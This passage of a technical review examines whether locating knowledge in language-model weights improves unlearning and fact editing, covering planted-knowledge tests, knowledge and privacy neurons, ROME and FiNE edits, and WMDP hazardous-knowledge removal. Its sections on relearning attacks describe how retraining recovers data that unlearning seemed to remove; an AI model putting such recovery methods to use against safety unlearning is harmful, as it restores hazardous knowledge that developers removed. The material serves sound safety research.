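AUC = P(a random planted weight scores higher than a random other weight) + ½P(the two tie)

Suppose unlearning changes two planted weights by 0.9 and 0.4 and three other weights by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each planted weight with each of the other three gives six pairs. The planted weight changes more in all but one of them, the pair 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A method that changed all five weights equally would score 0.5.

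The researchers also scored weights by whether unlearning reversed the change made by planting, or by whether it moved them more than the same procedure did in a model without planting. They report each method's highest AUC across these scores, so a low value can't come from an unlucky choice of score.

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model and can update any weight. MemFlex chooses modules by comparing forget and retain gradients. AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method that changes the output matrices of a few feed-forward layers, in a direction meant to leave other knowledge alone. They compared these with OracleGrad, which knows the 15 percent of weights assigned to the forget groups and updates nothing else. It uses a simple loss, gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set. These are the results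 for email addresses, with the 1B model first and the 7B model second:

| Method | Forget answers: tokens still correct (%) | Retained answers: tokens correct (%) | Change on MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
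| OracleGrad | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by almost 29 points, which is severe collateral damage. The drop was at least 25 points whichever kind of data was being unlearned, while OracleGrad's was never more than 1.5.

SimNPO's AUC of 0.515 means a planted weight outscored another weight in only 51.5 percent of pairs. If the weights of the retained people also count as correct, the AUC rises to 0.519. This suggests that SimNPO's slight tendency to score planted weights higher has little to do with whose data it was removing.

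On the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad on forgetting, retained tokens and MMLU, even though its localization precision was zero. However, after MemFlex, the model gave the retained answers an average probability that rounded to zero, compared with 99.9 percent after OracleGrad. SimNPO removed phone numbers from the same model more thoroughly than OracleGrad did, leaving 1.1 percent of the forget tokens correct rather than 11.0 percent.

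### What the precision score can and cannot test

OracleGrad's AUC is high by design, because it can't change any weight outside the forget groups. Its AUC is below 1 presumably because some planted weights did not change either. If the score were just the size of the change, an AUC of 0.915 would mean that 83 percent of the planted weights changed and the other 17 percent tied with the weights outside the forget groups.

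For MemFlex and AlphaEdit, the low scores are also largely due to the test's design. The planted weights are spread at random, so every large module contains about the same share of them. Any method that picks whole modules and changes them evenly will therefore score 0.5, even if it would choose well in a model that concentrates knowledge in certain modules. Uneven changes within a module could raise the score, but the researchers found no better precision within the modules these two methods edited.

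Gradients also carry little information about such a scattered location. The gradient for a single weight in a layer is

gᵢⱼ = sum over tokens of xⱼ × δᵢ

where xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. Whether planting changed this particular weight does not appear in the formula. It matters only through its small effect on x and δ, which the weight shares with all its neighbors in the same row or column. A planted weight and its unplanted neighbor can therefore have almost the same gradient.

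This may be why gradient-based methods did so much better in Chang and colleagues' injection test, which changed whole value vectors. In that test, integrated gradients found 29 percent of the planted neurons in Pythia-6.9B. *LACUNA* also tried assigning whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorized the data about equally well. The paper preferred scattered weights because they require no assumptions about the architecture, but whole neurons would have given localization methods a better chance.

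The AUC measures where weights moved during unlearning, not how well a gradient score ranked them beforehand. The two can differ considerably. For example, an optimizer that moves every weight by a similar amount will produce an AUC near 0.5 even if the planted weights have the largest gradients. So a low AUC is good evidence that unlearning did not concentrate on the planted weights, but weaker evidence about gradient saliency. *LACUNA* does not test SalUn's mask or WAGLE's ranking, and SimNPO has no localization step to evaluate.

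### Does the data come back?

For the relearning test, the researchers repeated the question-answering training on people whom the model had memorized but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked the model about each of 100 forgotten people up to 200 times and counted how many people's data it leaked at least once.

In models treated with MemFlex or AlphaEdit, the extra training brought back email addresses for a large share of the people. Fewer came back with SimNPO, and the fewest with OracleGrad. MemFlex on the 7B model is the most informative case because its forgetting had looked as complete as OracleGrad's before the extra training, so testing only the model's answers at that point would have missed the difference.

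The pattern did not hold for every kind of data. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's AUC was about 0.515. MemFlex, with an AUC of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. Precision therefore isn't necessary for passing this test. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's data, and for license numbers the two sets of people were identical in at least one model. Some records may be harder to remove, whichever weights change.

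How long each method ran could explain part of the ranking. SimNPO and OracleGrad each ran for 200 passes over the data, but MemFlex ran for only 20. SimNPO and MemFlex are almost equally imprecise, so precision can't explain the large difference in leakage between them, but SimNPO's longer training might.

The attack was also mild. It reused a procedure that trains only the last two layers, which contain none of the planted weights, and it used none of the forgotten data. An attacker who trained the whole model on a few of the forgotten records might recover more, and the ranking of the methods might change.

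### The control that *LACUNA* lacks

*LACUNA* does not report a test of OracleGrad's loss function on a random set of weights of the same size. OracleGrad uses a different loss function from SimNPO and updates only selected weights, which make up at most 15 percent of the model. The loss function, the choice of weights, or the smaller number of weights updated could each have reduced the damage to general knowledge. SimNPO's 29-point drop on MMLU might come mainly from updating the whole 7B model for 200 passes. If so, updating only a random 15 percent of the weights could also have prevented much of the drop.

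In these results, updating the true location was enough for good forgetting, good retention and relatively little leakage. The case for localization requires evidence that the same loss would have done worse if applied elsewhere, which the results don't provide.

A random control would be fairer if it drew its weights from the 70 percent that *LACUNA* assigns to no group. *LACUNA* puts the retained people in separate weights, which OracleGrad can't touch. If the control drew its 15 percent at random from everywhere outside the forget groups, about 18 percent of its weights (15 of the remaining 85 points) would belong to the retained people. It would then start at a disadvantage unrelated to missing the forgotten data. Comparing the fairer control with OracleGrad, using the same loss and relearning test, would show whether the true location itself made the difference.

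### Can both results be right?

Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of weights, while *LACUNA* concludes that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Lee and colleagues | *LACUNA* |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in | 10% of value vectors | 5% of individual weights per group |
| Where retained knowledge went | all weights | separate weights |
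| Retain data during unlearning | no | yes, in the training losses of MemFlex, SimNPO and OracleGrad |
| Alternative to the true location | same procedure, other vectors | other unlearning methods |
| Main outcome | forgetting against retention | final answers and relearning |

The most important difference is what each study compared. Lee and colleagues changed only the location and found no effect. *LACUNA* also changed the loss and the number of weights, so OracleGrad might have done just as well in the wrong location, and its better results do not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding.

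The two studies' results could also differ even if both are right about location. In the two-neuron example, changing the second neuron cancels the planted address but leaves it in the first neuron's value vector. The model answers as if the address were gone until further training disrupts this cancellation. Restoring the first neuron instead removes the address, so further training has nothing to recover. Location might therefore affect relearning without affecting Lee and colleagues' curves. A relearning test on their two sets of unlearned models would check this.

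Retained data may also matter. The true location's main advantage is that a solution that spares other answers exists there, but without retained data, nothing in the training favors that solution. Ordinary training on the retain set, which OracleGrad includes, could steer the update toward it. The same training could also make an update elsewhere compensate better, so its effect on the comparison is hard to predict.

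The size of the unit is less likely to explain the difference, though nobody has tested its effect with planted knowledge. In a supplementary experiment on ordinarily trained models, Lee and colleagues used WAGLE's original procedure, which ranks individual weights and updates the top 80 percent. Updating a random 80 percent did slightly better, with an AUES of 0.536 against 0.532. But with so large a mask, the choice of weights can make little difference.

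### How tidy is natural storage?

Planted knowledge may be easier to isolate than what a model learns on its own, because ordinary training doesn't confine knowledge to chosen weights. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) applied four localization techniques to 12 text classification tasks. They concluded that memorization happens gradually rather than in one place, and that its location depends on the task.

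How well unlearning works also depends on the kind of text memorized. *Memorization Sinks* describes small language models trained on 20,000 short stories plus some text repeated 128 times. In one version the repeated text was 100 ordinary stories, and in the other it was strings of random tokens attached to stories. Deleting the neurons chosen by integrated gradients removed the random strings well, but it removed the ordinary stories poorly and harmed the model more. A story shares its grammar and vocabulary with everything else the model has learned, so memorizing it can reuse the same neurons. Phone and license numbers are closer to random strings, which may be one reason SimNPO removed them so durably without targeting the weights that held them.

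Unlike ordinary storage, *LACUNA* also separates the people whose data should be forgotten from those whose data should be kept. Each experiment uses a different kind of data for each group, such as license numbers to forget and email addresses to keep, because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets were of the same kind. This setup doesn't test the harder problem of an engineer with a deletion request, who has to remove one person's email address and keep everyone else's.

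This kind of separation can reduce collateral damage even when the unlearning method uses no information about it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models of 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia articles. They used selective gradient masking, which confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small reserved part of the network, for a share of training that varied between models. The more they used masking, the more the models' internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

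They then unlearned biology from all six models with three standard methods, none of which used information about the reserved part. At the same level of forgetting, the model without any masking lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the models with the best separation, under both WGA and RMU. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the range of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than the separation between subjects. Still, the comparison suggests that the overlap between unwanted and wanted knowledge can limit unlearning whether or not anyone has located either. If so, knowing the true location may have helped little in Lee and colleagues' experiment because the planted answers shared their vectors, and much of the rest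 of the network, with the answers to be kept.

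## Editing facts at the neurons that attribution points to

Researchers know where planted knowledge is located and can test against it, but the facts that engineers want to change usually come from ordinary training. Since at least 2021, researchers have looked for such facts by giving each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to an answer, and then changing the neurons with the highest scores.

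### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and used integrated gradients to score its 36,864 feed-forward neurons by their effect on the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this with about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings, which should exclude neurons that respond to grammar or vocabulary. They called the remaining neurons, about four per fact, knowledge neurons.

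Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. When Dai and colleagues instead picked a similar number of neurons by activation alone, zeroing or doubling them changed the probability by less than 2 percent. But a 29 percent reduction is far from erasing the fact. It would lower a probability of 0.6 for "Dublin" to about 0.43, and "Dublin" might remain BERT's top answer.

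The zeroing result also follows partly from how Dai and colleagues chose the neurons. They scale one neuron at a time, as SIMU does, so with enough steps each neuron's score equals the drop in probability from deleting it. They therefore selected neurons whose deletion individually lowers the probability, then showed that deleting them together lowers it. The doubling result is better evidence because the score does not cover activations above their normal level.

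The neurons were only partly specific to one fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as two countries' capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. At that rate, nearly a third of the neurons for Ireland's capital would also matter for another country's capital.

### Facts or word patterns

Dai and colleagues also checked which sentences activate the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 on web sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, but 0.019 on sentences that mention only the subject. For Ireland, the sentences with the highest activation called Dublin "the capital and largest city", and those with the lowest described it as a place to visit. A neuron that encodes the fact would behave this way, but so would one that responds to the word "capital" near the name of a country.

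*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues for the explanation based on word patterns. The paper applies the same method to grammar and finds that changing two neurons can strongly affect whether a model matches a singular or plural determiner to its noun, as in "this book" and "these books". It also reports that edits to knowledge neurons often fail to produce the intended answer, and that the neurons rely on shallow cues. It concludes that a change in probability after an edit does not show that the edited neurons store knowledge.

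The grammar result alone doesn't rule out knowledge neurons, since a model could store both grammatical rules and facts in a few neurons. The low reliability of the edits is a more serious problem. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested editing at knowledge neurons on three newer models. Edit success was 17 to 21 percent, lower than the 22 to 27 percent the models scored before editing. However, the editing procedure adds scaled token embeddings to the chosen weights instead of training them, so the failure could come from the update method as well as the choice of neurons.

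Neurons that have a real effect may not be the only ones that could produce it. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined neurons that a classifier had selected, without gradients, because their activity predicts wrong answers. In one model, switching off nine of these neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. But across three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out, and resampling the training data changed the selection considerably. A similar check on knowledge neurons would show whether attribution picks the same four neurons when given a different set of prompts.

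### Privacy neurons

Dai and colleagues' score covers a single token, but an address or phone number takes many. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted the score by dividing each token's gradient by that token's probability and adding up the results. The total approximates the change in the log-probability of the whole sequence when one neuron goes from zero to its normal activation. When several passages need removing, DEPN finds the highest-scoring neurons for each passage and sets to zero the neurons that appear for the most passages.

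Wu and colleagues trained BERT on emails from the energy company Enron and zeroed 200 neurons, about 0.5 percent of the total, to remove 20 phone numbers. They measured leakage by exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the true one)

The rank is the true number's position when the model orders all possible numbers by probability. Average exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78, so a typical phone number moved about 60 times further down the list. The typical number still ranked about 300 times higher than in a BERT model that had never trained on the emails (exposure 1.58). DEPN closed about 42 percent of the gap to that BERT model for phone numbers, but only about 18 percent for names and for whole sentences. Perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

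The study mainly compares its method with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. Differential privacy lowered exposure to 3.12 but raised perplexity to 5.43. The comparison helps an engineer choose between methods, but it doesn't show whether selecting neurons by the gradient score works better than selecting them by another score.

In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a mask instead of computing a score. The mask uses the Hard Concrete formula that Chang and colleagues tested, but with a different objective. Training alternates between making personal data less likely and keeping the rest of the text likely, with a penalty for each neuron switched off. In GPT-Neo, an open model, bringing accuracy on personal data close to zero required switching off about 3.5 percent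 of the neurons, but accuracy on other text began to fall above 2 percent.

Chen and colleagues therefore settled for incomplete removal. On court rulings, the accuracy of the larger of their two models fell from 63.3 to 20.0 percent on personal data and from 80.0 to 74.7 percent on other text. The smaller model's accuracy on other text fell by 8.9 points, which is considerable for a method meant to preserve general ability. The masks for different subsets of the same kind of personal data also overlapped heavily. This suggests that the neurons are specific to a category such as dates or names, which would not help an engineer who has to remove only one person's details.

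The two methods also find personal data in different layers. DEPN's neurons were mostly in the top three of BERT's 12 layers, while those selected by the learned masks were spread almost evenly across GPT-Neo. Both results could be right, since the models differ. But the choice of method can also affect which layers are selected. For example, every score that Chang and colleagues tested favored the bottom layers, even though the planted neurons were spread at random.

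### Edits at traced layers and at random ones

Many fact-editing methods choose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which restores internal activations in a corrupted prompt. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies good layers to edit by editing facts at different layers. They found almost no relation between the size of the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there.

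The mathematics of a common type of edit suggests why. ROME, an editing method from 2022, adds a simple matrix to the output weights W of one feed-forward layer:

W_new = W + abᵀ

The edit changes the layer's output by (b · h)a, where h is the vector of the layer's neuron activations. The product b · h should be large when the text mentions the subject and near zero otherwise, and a pushes the model toward the new answer. An edit like this could work in any layer whose activations identify the subject, even if that layer didn't supply the original fact.

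An edit can also spread to other facts about the subject, because b responds to the subject whatever the question is. After Pan and colleagues used ROME to change an American actress's occupation to cello teacher, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic.

They then ran ROME with and without its localization step. They did the same for their own method, FiNE, which selects about 20 neurons per fact and trains a change to each one's value vector. FiNE's score for neuron i and answer token t is

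cᵢ = hᵢ × (uₜ · vᵢ)

where hᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's activation and value vector, and uₜ is the vector that the model uses to compute the token's final score. The product is the amount that the neuron adds directly to the token's score. FiNE computes no gradient, but activation times gradient would give the same result if the neuron had no effect through later layers and the model applied no final normalization.

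The table gives results in percent, with the chosen location first and a random one second:

| Method and model | Edit success | Success when the prompt uses another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.2 / 96.2 | 74.1 / 68.6 | 37.4 / 49.1 |
| ROME, LLaMA-2 | 98.7 / 96.8 | 72.2 / 70.2 | 49.1 / 62.9 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3 | 99.4 / 96.1 | 74.6 / 72.6 | 41.9 / 55.7 |
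| FiNE, GPT-J | 99.8 / 85.6 | 90.6 / 60.8 | 84.2 / 85.0 |
| FiNE, LLaMA-2 | 99.9 / 98.9 | 89.8 / 73.9 | 92.6 / 89.4 |
| FiNE, LLaMA-3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 89.6 / 79.0 | 90.5 / 84.1 |

Without causal tracing, ROME scored only 2 to 6 points lower on the first two measures and preserved more of the other facts, but the edited model's text became more repetitive. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding.

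FiNE's results are the best evidence for localization in this group of experiments. Editing random neurons almost always made LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 give the new answer to the original prompt. But when the prompt used another name for the subject, these edits succeeded 11 to 30 points less often than edits to the neurons FiNE selected. Testing only the original prompt would have missed most of the benefit of choosing neurons carefully.

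However, FiNE's advantage over random selection may come from how active its neurons are on the prompt rather than from what they store. If training adds a vector z to a neuron's value vector, the layer's output changes by hᵢz, where hᵢ is the neuron's activation. Editing a neuron that is nearly inactive on the prompt can therefore hardly change the answer, whatever z is. FiNE's score includes the activation as a factor, so it avoids such neurons, while random selection includes many of them. A fairer control would choose randomly among neurons that are about as active on the prompt as the ones FiNE selects.

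Edits can also succeed at different locations. FiNE selected most of its neurons from the upper layers, well above the layer that ROME edits. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to a single layer of LLaMA-2, edit success was at least 99 percent at each of the five layers they tried, from layer 5 to layer 25. The choice of layer still affected how well the edit generalized. When the prompt used another name for the subject, success rose from 73.7 percent at layer 5 to 87.3 percent at layer 20.

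Unlike a gradient score, causal tracing takes no derivatives. It replaces activations and measures the result, and it evaluates positions in the computation rather than individual weights. Hase and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that SalUn's mask or integrated gradients are bad ways to select what to change. It does undermine an assumption also behind many uses of gradient scores, that the parts with the most influence on an answer are the best ones to edit.

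### Attribution patching and fact lookup

Attribution patching connects causal tracing with gradients. Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every activation x that it replaces with a value x̃ from another prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effect without that run:

change in output ≈ (x̃ − x) · (gradient of the output with respect to x)

This is a first-order approximation. If x̃ is zero, it equals activation times gradient up to sign, which is the neuron counterpart of the weight-times-gradient score.

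Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared the locations chosen by attribution patching and causal tracing with one based on how the model retrieves a fact. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on facts about 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations. Its accuracy rose sharply between about layer 2 and layer 8, so they treated the feed-forward layers in that range as the place where the model looks up the sport. In their account, later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

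They then updated the chosen components by gradient descent, using the same number of weights for the located and random selections. These are the results, in percent, after they trained a model to forget which athletes play basketball:

| Components updated | Basketball answers, original prompt | Basketball answers, multiple choice | Other athletes correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
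| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After unlearning localized with attribution patching, the model never gave the right answer to the prompt used in training, but it still chose the right sport in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Updating the whole model removed much more of the knowledge, so in this case, using a gradient estimate of importance to choose where to update made unlearning less effective.

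The lookup layers' low score of 11 percent is harder to interpret. The questions offered four sports, so a model that knew nothing and guessed evenly would be right 25 percent of the time. A much lower score suggests that the model learned to avoid the word "basketball". Updating all the feed-forward layers brought the score closest to that 25 percent. The random selection may also have done poorly because of its settings. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, but gave the random components the settings from causal tracing.

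In a second task, Guo and colleagues trained the models to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports, so that rejecting one sport would not be enough. In multiple-choice questions, the rate of new answers was over 40 percentage points higher after edits to the lookup layers than after edits anywhere else. Editing the lookup layers also worked best in multiple-choice tests on CounterFact, a more varied collection of facts.

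In the relearning test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes and asked about the other half. Accuracy returned to as much as 63 percent after edits based on causal tracing, but only to about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33 percent. However, editing random components, random feed-forward layers or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that causal tracing found a bad place to edit for removing facts durably, but much weaker evidence that durable removal requires finding the lookup layers.

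Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to which weights the methods select. For 16 facts from CounterFact, attribution patching chose 60 percent of the weights in the feed-forward layers that extract the answer, but only 9 percent of those in the lookup layers. An update to the extraction layers can block one form of answer and leave the fact available for another. As further evidence, they found that classifiers could still read the true sport from early layers with almost 100 percent accuracy after edits based on causal tracing. That is partly unavoidable, since an edit to a late layer cannot change the activations before it. But it also shows why the model can still use the fact to answer other prompts after such an edit.

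Localization helped in these experiments, particularly when the question changed form. Guo and colleagues also removed facts more robustly by targeting the lookup layers, even when they deleted the same number of weights at each location. But finding those layers required a manual analysis of how the model answers. Their method for sports also works only for facts with a few possible answers, so an engineer could not use it directly for street addresses.

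### Locations that change during training

Every method so far chooses where to edit before the update starts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether that location stays relevant while the model trains. They measured how strongly each connection between weight matrices affected a task, and called the most important connections and matrices the task's circuit. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in these effects.

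Circuits moved substantially in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, even on examples that Mistral-7B already answered perfectly. Attention matrices usually changed more than feed-forward ones. During training on one set of factual statements, for example, attention matrices changed by 1.15 and feed-forward matrices by 0.46, in the paper's normalized units. If facts are mainly in feed-forward layers, a location found beforehand should stay useful longer for a fact than for a skill that depends on attention.

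The researchers then taught Mistral-7B five tasks while training it to keep its ability on a separate set of science questions. They updated either all the weights, 800 matrices from the original circuit, or 800 random matrices with the same balance of attention and feed-forward matrices. Updating either set of 800 worked better than updating all the weights, but the original circuit had no substantial advantage over the random matrices. On arithmetic, with 500 to 4,000 matrices updated, accuracy ranged from 71 to 76 percent for located matrices and from 72 to 75 percent for random ones.

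Localization did slightly better than random selection when the model had to forget facts about biology. The model answered 73.6 percent of the questions wrongly after updates to the located matrices and 71.6 percent after updates to random ones. It also kept slightly more of its other ability, with 45.7 percent accuracy compared with 44.1 percent. *Navigating by Old Maps* attributes such gains to the relative stability of feed-forward layers, but gives no margin of error for these two differences of about 2 points each.

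To check whether outdated locations were the problem, the researchers trained the whole model, found the new circuit, and restarted training with updates only to that circuit. This worked considerably better on arithmetic, which supports their explanation, but the method requires first completing the unrestricted training that localization is supposed to replace.

The paper also argues that gradient scores predict future changes better than other methods do. On arithmetic, the circuit moved by 1.31 with WAGLE's selection and 1.29 with DEPN's. CLUE, which compares the circuits for material to forget and material to keep, moved it by 1.27 with attribution patching and 1.55 with learned masks. Accuracy on the science questions was 25 or 26 percent in all four cases. Random selections on the same task moved the circuit by between 1.21 and 1.41, a range that includes all three gradient-based results.

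## Removing hazardous knowledge through gradient-chosen weights

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides the multiple-choice questions that most of this research uses to measure hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 1,273 biology questions, and another part covers cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25 percent. The questions test whether a model can pick out correct facts, not whether it could guide someone through a dangerous project, so a low score is only indirect evidence that the model has lost a capability.

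A capability is harder to locate than a memorized address because it is spread over many facts. When a method averages gradients over thousands of texts, the highest-scoring weights are likely to be the ones that encode what the texts share, and much of what they share is ordinary biology. Even separating hazardous texts from harmless ones is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98 percent of the hazardous biology in a training set, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

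Simple facts also share weights. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report by the developers of the unlearning method MUDMAN, describes a model trained to forget that the capital of France is Paris. The model also forgot that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75 percent as strongly. The effect barely carried over to languages with other alphabets, so the developers guess that the model mostly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context. They suspect that unlearning hazardous biology similarly removes many harmless concepts.

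Li and colleagues also introduced RMU, which Lee and colleagues used in their planting experiment and which has become a standard method for comparison. It minimizes

‖h(forget text) − cu‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is a layer's activations in the model being trained, h₀ is the same layer's activations in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. The first term scrambles the activations on hazardous text, and the second preserves them on harmless text. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower scores on the biology questions without greatly reducing general knowledge. The researcher chooses a small group of layers beforehand, so RMU doesn't need a gradient score to decide where to act.

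### The gradient ratio and its random control

GRIN does use such a score. It selects weights with a large forget gradient relative to their retain gradient, and adds noise to them before unlearning. Anjarlekar and Pombra tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used two unlearning losses: NPO and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The table gives accuracy in percent on WMDP, where lower is better, and then on MMLU, where higher is better:

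| Weights updated | NPO: WMDP / MMLU | Gradient difference: WMDP / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 / 58.5 | 45.0 / 58.5 |
| All | 28.2 / 57.1 | 25.2 / 58.0 |
| Random | 34.0 / 58.0 | 26.1 / 57.7 |
| Largest forget gradients | 27.4 / 56.5 | not reported |
| WAGLE | 27.4 / 56.2 | 27.4 / 56.0 |
| Gradient ratio, no noise | 28.0 / 57.0 | 26.1 / 58.2 |
| Gradient ratio with noise (GRIN) | 26.0 / 57.7 | 25.2 / 58.0 |

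The rows without noise show the effect of weight choice alone. With gradient difference, the ratio and the random mask forgot equally well, and the ratio kept half a point more on MMLU. With NPO, the random mask forgot 6 points less but kept 1 point more, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap. The ratio did no better than updating every weight under NPO. Adding noise improved the ratio's result by 2 points, but Anjarlekar and Pombra report no random mask with noise, so their results don't show that the selection rule produced GRIN's best result. These figures are averages over three runs, without margins of error.

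The ratio looked better on TOFU's invented authors. When the model was trained to decline questions about a tenth of the authors, the ratio mask without noise left 1.6 percent of the key facts in the unwanted answers and 93.3 percent in the retained ones, compared with 2.7 and 86.6 percent for a random mask. In the test of removing only 5 percent of the authors, all ten retention scores listed for GRIN are identical to those for the random mask. This is probably a copying error, but if the numbers are right, random selection did at least as well.

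### Retraining on some of the removed facts

These scores describe a model immediately after unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. If unlearning removed a model's knowledge that an organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should not differ predictably from those the model would have had if the true year were 1949. In information-theoretic terms, the unlearned weights and the founding year should have zero mutual information.

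Nobody can compute that quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and ask about the remaining fifth. The facts are independent, so the retraining can't teach the held-out answers. If the model now gets them right, it must have kept the information. They calculate

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

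with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts after the same retraining.

For knowledge from a model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, gradient difference and training on random incorrect answers. This was when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5 percent. The facts included historical dates, school subjects and a filtered version of WMDP, and the main model was Llama 3 8B. Stronger unlearning with RMU still left the historical dates recoverable, even at a setting that reduced accuracy on retained questions to 25 percent.

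The results differed for invented people's birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high with RMU but fell below 35 percent with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that experiments on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more durable than it is. The warning applies to TOFU, and perhaps to the planted answers in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

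In one check, they trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers, with the second half frozen, until accuracy reached 98 percent. They then froze the first half and unlearned using only the second half. Accuracy on the unwanted birthdays dropped to 35 percent, but retraining brought it back to 83 percent. The information still had to be there, because the layers that held it had not changed. Updating the wrong layers can therefore suppress an answer without removing the information behind it. The check did not include the same unlearning on the first half, so it doesn't show how much better that would have worked.

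The test works only for facts that don't help a model guess one another. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because some of its questions test skills and others rely on the same information. They say their method can't test whether a whole capability such as coding has been removed, since training on some tasks would teach the others. High recovery on WMDP facts therefore shows that the knowledge survived, but low recovery would not show that the model had lost a hazardous capability.

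### Choosing whole blocks of layers

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, designed a method, KUnBR, to withstand this kind of retraining. They blame its success on "cover layers", which unlearning changes so that they block an answer still held elsewhere. For each layer l, they calculate

Kₗ = average over the forget examples of the sum of |gradient| over the layer's weights

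and call the result knowledge density. The procedure is:

1. Apply gradient difference to the whole model as a warm-up.
2. Group neighboring layers into blocks and select those with the highest total density, excluding any block that contains the last two layers.
3. Put one selected block into a copy of the original model, freeze everything else, and run gradient difference again, so that no altered layers shield the block.
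4. Return the block to the unlearned model and repeat with the next.

The exclusion in step 2 weakens the case for the score. Gradients rise sharply in the last two layers, but Guo, Wen and colleagues think this is because those layers produce the output, not because they store more knowledge. When they reinserted only blocks near the output, accuracy on the forget set hardly fell. Gradient size alone would have led the method to a poor choice of layers, so the researchers had to add a separate assumption about where knowledge is stored.

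These are the results, in percent, on the filtered WMDP questions with Llama 3 8B, which started at 65.6:

| Method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after retraining | Reasoning score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 30.5 | 62.4 | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.9 | 40.1 | 53.5 |
| Random incorrect answers | 26.2 | 52.2 | 1.2 | 56.2 |
| NPO | 35.6 | 58.4 | 5.9 | 52.8 |
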